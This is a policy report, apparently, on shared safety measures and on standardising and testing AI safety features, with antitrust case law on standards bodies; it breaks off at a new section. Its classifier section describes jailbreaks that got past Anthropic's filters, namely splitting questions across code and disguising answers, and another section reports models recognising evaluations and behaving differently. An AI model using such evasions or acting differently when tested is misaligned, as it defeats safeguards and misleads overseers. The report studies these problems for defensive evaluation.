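Volvo began selling cars with a three-point seat belt in 1959. Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had designed ejection seats, ran one strap across the chest and another across the hips, and joined them at a buckle the driver could fasten with one hand. Volvo says it let every other carmaker use the patent for free.

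Other carmakers were slow to copy Volvo's design. Several US states began to require lap belts in the early 1960s, and most new American cars soon had them in the front seats, but belts across the chest remained rare. A federal standard made chest belts compulsory in the front of most new cars from January 1968, more than eight years after Volvo introduced its design. Even then, many American manufacturers fitted separate lap and chest belts, and the combined belt became standard in the front seats only with the 1974 models.

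Bohlin had published strong evidence for the three-point belt by then. In 1967 he reported that in 28,000 accidents involving Volvos in Sweden, people without belts had died even at low speeds, but nobody wearing the three-point belt had died in a crash below 60 miles an hour.

In 1983, only about 14% of Americans in government surveys were wearing seat belts. New York passed the first state law requiring seat belt use in 1984, and most other states followed. National use reached about half by 1990 and about 91% in the early 2020s. Use rose much faster in Britain, where the share of front-seat occupants wearing belts went from around 40% to more than 90% within months of a law that took effect in January 1983.

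Using the car itself to force people to wear seat belts worked less well. US regulators required most 1974 models to include a device that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement within about a year. AI users might react similarly to a compulsory classifier that often blocked harmless requests.

Nobody can tell how much more slowly the belt would have spread if Volvo had charged for it. The free patent removed one excuse for not installing it, and probably made the 1968 standard easier to defend, because regulators weren't forcing carmakers to pay a competitor. But the big increases in use came when governments made people wear belts. Free access also avoided the legal trouble American carmakers faced when they pooled their patents on smog controls.

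### Shared fingerprints of illegal images

Online platforms have the nearest equivalent to a shared AI classifier. In 2009, Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA to find known images of child sexual abuse. The software converts a picture to shades of grey, shrinks it to a standard size and divides it into a grid. It then measures how the brightness changes within each square and records the results as a list of numbers, called a hash.

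PhotoDNA's hash changes only slightly when someone resizes or compresses a picture, whereas an ordinary computer hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. A platform can therefore look for hashes that are close to one on a list of hashes of illegal images. It doesn't need copies of the images themselves, and nobody can readily recover a clear picture from a hash.

Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA free of charge to qualifying organisations. The hashes come mainly from bodies such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, whose analysts look at the images before listing them. A small platform can therefore use the system without contributing anything. In the terms of the three-firm example, it free-rides on invention but not on adoption, which does little harm because the platform still blocks the images.

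Companies can also choose not to search for child abuse images, because US law only requires platforms to report the ones they know about. In 2023, Facebook made about 17.8 million reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and Apple made 267. The gap is partly due to differences in how people use the two companies' services, and not all of the reports came from hash matching. Apple announced its own matching system in 2021 but abandoned it the next year after privacy advocates objected that governments could use it to search for other material. The company faced criticism and lawsuits, but no US regulator could penalise it for not scanning.

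The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a similar database for terrorist images and videos. A member that finds such material can add its hash and a label for the type of content. Other members can check uploads against the hash, and each company decides whether to remove a match. The database held about 300,000 distinct hashes in 2020. GIFCT's public reports have mostly given totals for the whole database, so outsiders can't tell how many members add hashes and how many only use those added by others.

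The accuracy of these systems is only partly known. Farid has estimated that PhotoDNA wrongly matches an innocent picture at most about once in 10 billion comparisons. Microsoft keeps the algorithm confidential, which has limited independent testing. Researchers who tested similar algorithms found that people could often avoid a match by making small, deliberate changes to an image.

After the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, many users uploaded altered copies of the attacker's video at once. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it blocked before anyone could see them. The other 300,000 got through at first, many of them edited or filmed from a screen. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and shared their hashes with the other members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism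 (GIFCT).

Errors of judgement are harder to count. Analysts can usually agree whether a picture shows child abuse, but a clip of an execution could be propaganda in one post and news or evidence of a war crime in another. If one company lists such a clip by mistake, the error can spread to every member that removes matches automatically. GIFCT has not published an error rate that would show how often this happens.

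Hash-sharing succeeded partly because it burdens platforms so little. Matching needs little computing power, rarely blocks a legitimate customer and reveals nothing about the platform's main product. An AI classifier has to judge requests nobody has seen before, so it makes more mistakes and costs more to run. AI developers could more easily copy hash-sharing itself, by sharing fingerprints of known attacks, such as prompts that have already got past one company's filter. Attackers could reword the prompts, much as users edited the Christchurch video, but they would have to do some new work for each company.

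### The four cases compared

| Case | Who pays | Who checks | What happens to a firm that stays out | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Member companies | Members themselves, then outside auditors from 2005 | It can't belong to the trade association | Pollution no lower and possibly 16% higher; fewer accidents; no detectable effect from audits |
| INPO | Utilities, according to how many reactors they own | INPO staff and employees of other utilities, alongside the NRC | It needs equivalent oversight and may lose its insurance | Risk of unplanned shutdowns down by about half, with no comparison group |
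| Three-point belt | Volvo for the design, carmakers and buyers for the belts | Regulators for installation, police for use | Nothing at first; after 1968 it couldn't legally sell most new cars in the US without chest belts | US belt use of about 14% in 1983 and 91% in the early 2020s |
| PhotoDNA and GIFCT | Microsoft, child-protection bodies and the larger platforms | Analysts for child abuse images, each company for terrorist material | Mostly criticism in the US | Millions of copies blocked, but no public figure for the share missed |

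These cases are not a fair sample of industry safety programmes. Researchers have little to study when a scheme achieves nothing and closes, while a survivor such as INPO has staff, admirers and decades of records. Some failures become well known because they end in disaster. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a voluntary scheme, begun in 2004, under which the largest US investment banks assessed their own risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission ended it during the 2008 financial crisis. The same year, a dam in Tennessee released more than a billion gallons of coal ash, after electric utilities persuaded the government to rely on their own plan for managing such waste.

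Programmes also tend to start in unusual industries. Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes emerged where the public thought an industry was dangerous or could not control itself. Companies in that position have more to gain than others from improving, and also from appearing to improve.

Responsible Care may look worse than the other programmes partly because researchers could check its results. Federal law made non-members report their emissions too, and King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Members and non-members could be easier to compare in AI, because an outside laboratory can run the same tests on any publicly available model, whether or not its developer has joined a standards body. To measure the effect of joining, the laboratory would have to start testing before the standards body started operating.

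## Technical evidence: which AI safety features can be specified and tested

An outside laboratory can compare AI developers only if people agree on what it should measure. A specification for an AI safety feature should therefore work as reliably as one for a phone. Developers who follow it should provide about the same protection, and any two laboratories testing the same system should agree on whether it has that protection.

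### How Anthropic trains a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's filters against weapons requests in unusual detail. Training starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the permitted topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The forbidden ones include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and producing them in bulk.

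An AI model without safety training then writes requests that fall under each rule, with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Another model generates new attacks. The company trains two classifiers on all of these examples, plus ordinary harmless conversations so that the classifiers don't learn to block all chemistry questions. One classifier reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

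A filter can look excellent or useless depending on its threshold. Anthropic set a strict threshold for an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could extract answers to ten questions about weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No jailbreak they reported got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, so the company could not have sold it.

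Anthropic then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. With these classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95% of jailbreak attempts that used tricks absent from the training data, compared with 14% without them. Its refusal rate on ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and it needed 23.7% more computing power. The 95% comes from an automated test, and the people who had spent 3,000 hours attacking the prototype did not attack this version.

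*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past the older design. Some split a dangerous question into pieces, scattered them through a long computer program, and told the model to reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so the classifier that checked only the answer did not flag it. The new system checks the answer together with the question.

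It also saves money by working in two stages. A probe screens all conversations and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The probe multiplies each of the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, by a learned weight and adds up the results. In one example from the paper, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

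| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Result under attack | 95% of test jailbreaks refused | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals | 0.38 points added | 0.05% of traffic |
| Computing cost | 23.7% on top of the model's own | 3.5% of what the previous classifiers cost |

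The two columns are hard to compare, even though both come from one company, because Cunningham and colleagues did not repeat the test behind the 95%. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Their 3.5% is also a share of the older filter's cost. If that filter still added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new one adds a little under 1%.

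The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the new design's improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused only 0.073% of traffic.

Luck may explain part of the gain in security. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance, assuming the attempts are independent. Specialists outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

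### What another developer could reuse

Anthropic has published the written rules, so a rival could adopt them, but two developers using the same rules would not get the same filter. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally caught more attacks when they were larger and were trained on more data and more kinds of disguise. A richer developer would therefore get better protection from the same text. Anthropic also left out some details of the method to keep attackers from using them.

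Sharing the training data would make the two filters more alike, and the same data can train several types of classifier. Sharing the weights would be more awkward, because the larger classifier in the 2026 system is a modified version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial product that competes with OpenAI's. That classifier would probably work on OpenAI's models, because its only input is text. The probe would not, because its weights are fitted to one model's activations. OpenAI would have to rebuild the probe, which accounts for 55% of the final score on suspicious conversations.

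The general method transfers between companies more easily than its details. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI, like Anthropic, screens traffic with a fast classifier and calls one that uses more compute when necessary. OpenAI's first stage checks for sensitive topics such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for harmful conversations directly. The two companies arrived at the same two-stage structure without a standards body.

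If a standard set a required result instead, as telecom standards mostly do, it would need at least a minimum block rate for attacks and a maximum refusal rate for ordinary conversations, because a filter that refuses everything blocks every attack. Both of Anthropic's papers set thresholds using WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the 2026 paper calibrates most of its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of them. A standards body could require every filter to stop a given share of attacks while refusing no more than 0.1% of a similar collection, which would have to stay private, like test questions.

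Measuring the share of attacks stopped is harder. Anthropic has an AI grader compare each answer with a checklist of the details an unprotected model would give. In the 2025 bounty programme, nine reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions when an answer needed only half the detail to count, but none succeeded on more than five when it had to match the unprotected model's answer in full. Some participants asked for very long answers, which matched more items on the checklist without being much more useful. Two laboratories with different checklists could therefore get different results for the same filter.

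The bounty programme also gave a practical reason to test the finished product as well as the classifier. A programming error elsewhere in the system let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had detected harmful content.

Any fixed list of attacks will become outdated, as the older design's list did within a year. Anthropic's response is to automate the search for new attacks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building a system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. The company compared the system with bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September. A neutral laboratory with such a system could attack every developer's filter for the same number of hours, which would be fairer than replaying old prompts. The laboratory would need strong security,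 because the system could be used to break any developer's safeguards.

### Filters that anyone can download

Some developers have avoided the transfer problem by publishing their classifiers' weights. Meta's Llama Guard 3, released in 2024, sorts requests and answers into hazard categories written by MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Google's ShieldGemma, also released in 2024, comes in three sizes and screens for sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment.

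OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy from whoever runs it, rather than using a fixed list, and reasons about whether a conversation breaks that policy. A standards body could write one policy for everybody to run on the same weights. Two developers would then get nearly the same decisions, which is as close as any current AI safety feature comes to a telecom specification. However, reasoning about every message is slower than running a probe, and OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

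Developers of open filters have mostly reported scores on fixed sets of labelled examples, so their results can't be compared with those from Anthropic's bounty programmes. Because attackers can download these filters too, they would suit a small company without a safety team better than a frontier developer worried about biological weapons. A standard could still name one as a minimum and let developers substitute anything that performed better on the same test.

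### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Anthropic hoped this would help "establish production-ready best practices", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. The exercise offers some of the best evidence on whether safety tests written at one frontier developer work on another's models.

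OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models because the safeguards would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore show how the models themselves behave, but little about the products customers use, which also include filters.

| OpenAI's test | Question it was meant to answer | Result |
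|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Does the model keep to its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them? | The Claude models matched or slightly beat OpenAI's best |
| Jailbreaking | Do the safeguards trained into the model hold up? | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Does the model invent facts? | The Claude models declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini declined fewer and made more things up |
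| Scheming | Does the model deceive people or work against its instructions? | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models it tested. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

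OpenAI warned readers against using these results to rank the models. It had dropped the tests that depend on developers' instructions, because the two companies' models receive those in different formats. For one of the remaining tests, people had searched for prompts that defeated particular models, and OpenAI then gave the same prompts to the other models, so Claude may have had weaknesses that nobody had looked for. The automatic grader also made mistakes, and in one jailbreak test the Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for them.

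Better software can't settle how the hallucination test should weigh avoiding wrong answers against giving correct ones. Suppose one model declines 70 out of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another declines 10 and gets 50 right and 40 wrong. The first misleads people less often, but the second gives more than three times as many correct answers. A standards body would have to decide which matters more before it could say which model had passed, and a hospital might weigh these differently from a novelist.

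The two companies' access to each other's systems depended on goodwill. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools the same month, after OpenAI allegedly broke Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. A body like the planned SAFA would need access that continued during such disputes.

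Even so, OpenAI found the other company's models fairly easy to test and thought more standardisation would make it easier still. Most of the obstacles look fixable. Developers could agree on a message format and a grader, and testers could search for new attacks on each model instead of reusing old ones.

### Tools that several developers already share

Inspect, software that the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024, solves the problem of writing tests in a common format. A tester writes a set of questions, the steps the model goes through to answer them, and a scoring rule. The software can then run this package on many companies' models. Two laboratories using the same package will follow the same procedure, though a model may answer differently from one run to the next. Inspect does not specify which questions to ask or what score is good enough.

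MLCommons published the first full version of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, in December 2024. It has about 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to weapons of mass destruction. Developers can practise on half the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for the official test. Several AI models assess the answers, and each system gets one of five grades from "poor" to "excellent". The top grade requires fewer than 0.1% unacceptable answers, or fewer than 12 in a test of 12,000.

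This is a true conformity test of the finished system with its filters on. But the first version tested systems with one question at a time, without the elaborate jailbreaks that Anthropic's attackers used. A good grade therefore shows that a system behaves decently with ordinary users, but it is much weaker evidence that the system can resist a determined attacker.

Anthropic has released Petri, a more open-ended tool that uses AI agents to invent test situations for another model, and describes it on its *Alignment Science Blog*. Developers can't memorise the situations because they aren't written in advance. But two runs may use different situations, so a standard based on Petri would need to require many runs and allow for some random variation in the scores.

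### How a fixed test wears out

A test stops distinguishing between models once they all pass. In the 2025 exercise, o3, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 all scored 100% on a test in which users tried to extract a secret password. The test can still catch a new model that does badly, but it can't show which of these three is safest. A perfect score also doesn't prove that failures are negligible. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 independent questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million similar requests.

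Test scores make a model look safer than it is if the developer trains it on leaked questions. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 10% of a suite's 1,000 questions. If 400 of the questions leak and the developer trains the model to refuse them, the measured rate falls to 6%, although the model is as dangerous as before on new questions. Keeping half the questions secret, as AILuminate does, would expose this, because the model would do much better on the public questions than on the secret ones. But this would work only while those questions stayed secret, and every official test sends them to the developer's servers.

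Training a model on public safety tests can produce real improvements. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to raise a model's scores on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had not trained on and in Petri's improvised situations, and they worked on models more than four times as large. A standard built on public tests might therefore push developers to make real improvements, but only for failures that somebody already knows how to measure. The public score would still be a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

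Models can also recognise a test and behave better because of it, like a car programmed to run cleanly only on the test bench. But models can do this without anyone programming them to. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6, it found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI showing that such awareness affects what models do.

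Telecom standards bodies publish their test methods so that everyone can prepare, but doing the same for AI safety could make the tests less reliable. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a 2026 research digest, reports a finding that models score as safer on benchmarks if their training data describe how the evaluations are designed. Because developers train models on text from the internet, a published test procedure could end up in the training data even if every question stayed secret.

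Developers have responded by relying less on fixed test suites. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists them as one of three methods, along with monitoring models during training and use and having testers search for bad behaviour. OpenAI has also begun letting outsiders examine its tests inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, agreed in November 2026, of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research agreed to place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own safety controls.

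Inspectors who work on site are more like the nuclear industry's visiting teams than a telecom laboratory with a list of test cases. They can notice problems that no test suite covers, but two teams might well reach different conclusions about the same developer. A standard could more easily specify the inspectors' access and what they may publish than determine what they find.

### Interpretability tools

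A tool that reads a model's internal activity might catch a model that is behaving well only for a test. Anthropic used such a tool to discover what Claude Opus 4.6 had left unsaid. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes a set of activations in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for close matches, so the description has to carry much of the original information.

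Interpretability researchers share much of their work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished versions for popular open models. These releases add to the Gemma Scope tools from Google DeepMind. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced code and a public demonstration for the J++ lens, which identifies concepts a model is using partway through its computation.

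Two developers who retrain such a tool on their own models may not get equally good results, and a laboratory can't easily check the tool's descriptions. It can look up the answer to a chemistry question, but it has no independent record of what a model was "thinking". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful. The descriptions still grew more informative, and other methods supported the main findings about Opus 4.6.

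A standards body could partly solve this problem by hiding known flaws in test models and certifying tools that find them. In a similar test, the same researchers had AI agents investigate a model deliberately made to misbehave, and agents with the tool did better than agents without it. Planted flaws may be easier to detect than natural ones, though, so a certified tool might still miss the problems that matter.

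Anthropic already bases some of its live monitoring on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In December 2026 the team announced that it had moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the need for such work has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for a human reader to check.

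Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change of direction a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) described many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. A standard that required developers to depend on such tools would be premature, but one that asked them to report their findings would at least help show how often the tools work.

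The GAVEL research project comes closer to a shared specification. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) explains that its rules combine small elements that a detector can recognise in a model's activations, such as "create content" and "personal information". A combination of elements might indicate a phishing attack. The researchers want an open collection of rules, like those security teams already share for spotting malware and network intrusions.

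Developers could share rules of this kind, but not activations. Each developer would probably have to train its own detectors, and a laboratory could then use sample conversations to check whether the "personal information" detector responded when it should. This would divide the work much as telecom standards do. GAVEL was still a research project when its developers prepared to present it in the summer of 2026.

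### What formal bodies have published

The formal standards bodies have mostly written about how companies should manage AI. Their best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023 after roughly three years of work. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as a standard for how an organisation runs its processes. Two developers could therefore both be certified even if one had a far better weapons filter than the other. The chemical industry's audits, which had no detectable effect on emissions, also examined management systems.

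ETSI's standard EN 304 223 is more technical. It sets basic security requirements for AI systems under 13 principles that run from design to retirement. Developers have to consider threats such as poisoned training data, keep track of their models and data, control access and test before release. The standard is designed to protect AI systems from attackers and hardly deals with people who use a working system to cause harm. It prescribes security practices but doesn't specify a particular classifier or pass rate.

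CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the EU's AI Act. A company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, which is a stronger incentive than ISO or ETSI can offer alone. The European Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025. The first draft reached public consultation in October 2025, and the two bodies adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

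| Standard | Date | Time taken | What it prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Roughly three years | A management process |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | First version April 2025, European standard January 2026 | 11 months from a British government draft to the first version, 20 to the European standard | Security practices |
| CEN and CENELEC standards for the AI Act | Due April 2025; first consultation draft October 2025 | 29 months from request to first consultation draft | Mainly management processes, with requirements on matters such as accuracy and robustness |

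ETSI was quickest because it started from a code of practice that the British government had already drafted. The European bodies had a harder task because they were turning a new law into requirements for products as different as recruitment software and medical devices. Their standards also cover high-risk uses, not frontier models. The Commission had independent experts draft a separate code of practice for those models, which took about ten months.

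### Should formal bodies leave the frontier to others?

Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, argue that formal bodies should keep to well-understood, "trailing-edge" problems and partner with newer, faster organisations, which should write the detailed specifications at the "leading edge". They interviewed 50 experts, including standards writers, standards users and people at competing organisations. The interviewees respected the formal bodies for their procedures and international membership, but described problems with adoption, participation, value-laden questions and speed.

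Anthropic's classifiers illustrate how a safety design can change faster than a standards process. Anthropic published the design in January 2025 and had replaced it by January 2026, after attackers found two ways round it. If ISO had begun to standardise the design when it was published, a three-year process would end in January 2028. ISO reviews its standards every five years, according to Ziosi and colleagues, so the obsolete version might stay in force until 2033. A standard for management processes ages much more slowly, because a company will need somebody in charge of risk whatever filters it uses.

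3GPP, the standards body for mobile telephony, seems to contradict the argument because it works by consensus among hundreds of companies and yet specifies new technology, often before anyone has built the product. It completes a new release about every two years. But its members have a strong reason to agree because of the network effect, and AI developers lack that reason. Even a body as fast as 3GPP would be too slow for attacks that change every few months.

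Their evidence is weaker on safety features. They studied fairness in language models and warn that the case is not representative. People disagree deeply about what fairness means, and discrimination law differs between countries, whereas nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help make nerve gas. Formal standards bodies may therefore find it easier to agree on the aim of a weapons filter than on that of a fairness test, though they would still have to settle how many harmless chemistry questions the filter may refuse.

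A faster partner also has drawbacks. The candidates include MLCommons, the government AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers. A small group of developers can update a test within weeks partly because it consults fewer people, and it may be tempted to write a test that its members already pass. Ziosi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in developers' own safety policies, which address frontier risks that formal standards ignore but often don't define risk or explain their choice of thresholds.

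Splitting the work would not be enough to get the resulting standards adopted. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said take-up of international AI standards was low, partly because of competing documents from consortia and governments. In some industries, large customers force suppliers to get certified, but AI buyers are spread across so many sectors that few have this power.

The division could work technically if the formal standard contained only requirements that change slowly. It might require developers to screen for weapons requests, have an independent laboratory test the complete product, and publish the result. It could leave the attacks, the grader and the pass rate to a separate test, maintained by an organisation that can update it faster. Standards writers can already do this with an undated reference, which always points to the latest edition of another document.

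An undated reference would also let the faster organisation change the standard's requirements without anyone else's approval. If a law required developers to follow the standard, a private group could tighten or loosen a legal duty by editing its test. A regulator could approve each new edition of the test before it took effect, provided it could do so within weeks.

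## Court and agency decisions: what competitors may agree on

A group of developers that can change a safety test within weeks could use the test to shut out a rival. They could also agree not to do better than the test requires. Courts and regulators have applied antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, to both kinds of agreement in cases about boilers, plastic pipes and car exhausts.

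### Why agreements between rivals are suspect

A company with competitors can lose customers to a cheaper or better product. If three AI developers secretly agree to charge at least $30 a month, none of them has to worry that the other two will undercut that price. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute since 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would ban almost every business contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

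Some agreements, such as price fixing and the division of markets, are illegal in themselves, or "per se" (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). A court that finds such an agreement doesn't ask whether the price was fair, and executives who took part can go to prison.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits to it. The plaintiff usually has to show harm before the companies have to show a benefit, such as a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case normally receive three times their losses, so even a small risk of losing can deter a cautious company.

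### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who designed bridges, factories and airports. From 1964 its code of ethics barred them from discussing fees until the client had chosen an engineer. If a city insisted on comparing firms' prices for a bridge, an engineer had to withdraw. When the government sued in 1972, the society replied that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public.

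The trial judge rejected this defence without examining whether price competition made bridges less safe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that he didn't need to examine that question. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, so companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The Court called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", but left the society free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

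AI developers who agreed to release models more slowly would have the same difficulty. In the race models, competition can make AI more dangerous, but a US court would probably reject this as a defence. The developers would have to argue that their agreement improved the market, for example by giving customers reliable information about safety. That is harder to argue for a weapons filter, because most of the people it protects are not the developer's customers. This also encourages developers to free-ride, which is the problem the agreement would be meant to solve.

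### How companies have used standards against rivals

The American Gas Association tested gas heaters and put a seal of approval on those that passed. It refused to approve the heaters made by Radiant Burners. In its complaint, Radiant Burners (1958) alleged that the tests followed no fixed, objective standard and that manufacturers of competing burners sat on the committee that made the decision. Two gas companies then refused to supply gas for the unapproved heaters, so buyers could not use them.

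In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated Radiant's case, which the lower courts had dismissed. The Court treated the alleged refusal to supply gas as a group boycott, which was then illegal per se, so Radiant didn't need to show that the public had also been harmed. The justices had only the company's allegations before them and did not decide whether anyone had rigged the tests. In 1985 the Court limited the per se rule mainly to groups that have market power or control something their rivals need. The leading AI developers and the cloud companies that invest in them might well fit that description.

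Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, to stop the boiler from overheating or exploding. Its main competitor, McDonnell & Miller, had dominated the market for decades with a device that lacked the time delay in Hydrolevel's. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the committee that interpreted the relevant part of the boiler code for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Forty-six states had adopted the code.

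According to the Supreme Court's opinion, available from FindLaw, James and the committee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who answered the question he had helped write. By calling his reply "unofficial", he avoided showing it to the rest of the committee. ASME sent the reply on its stationery, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

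In 1982 the Court held ASME liable, even though it was a non-profit and had not approved the scheme. The Court reasoned that if ignorance were a defence, a standards body would have a reason not to supervise its volunteers. It said it was not ruling on good-faith interpretations with reasonable support in safety. An AI standards body would depend on engineers from competing developers, so it would need to stop those engineers from answering questions about each other's products.

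*Allied Tube* (1988) was a dispute over the hollow tubes that carry electrical wires through buildings. Almost all of them were steel until a rival began selling plastic ones in 1980 and asked the National Fire Protection Association to allow them in its electrical code. Many state and local governments adopted the code as law, and many insurers refused to cover buildings that did not follow it. A panel of the association approved the plastic tubes, which left the final decision to a vote at the annual meeting.

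Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel tubes, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied's 155 recruits included the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and travel, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, it would have passed by about 390 to 164.

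The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe because it might release toxic fumes when burned. It still found Allied liable and put the rival's loss at $3.8 million, which the law tripled to $11.4 million. Allied argued that it was trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally protects. The Court rejected this argument because the association was a private body and people with a financial interest had made its decision.

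The Court said that antitrust law tolerates private standard-setting only on the understanding that it is non-partisan and helps competition. Following its own rules would therefore not protect an AI body from antitrust liability if those rules let a few developers control the result. 3GPP's limit of 16 votes for related companies would have made Allied's plan much harder to carry out.

### The smog case

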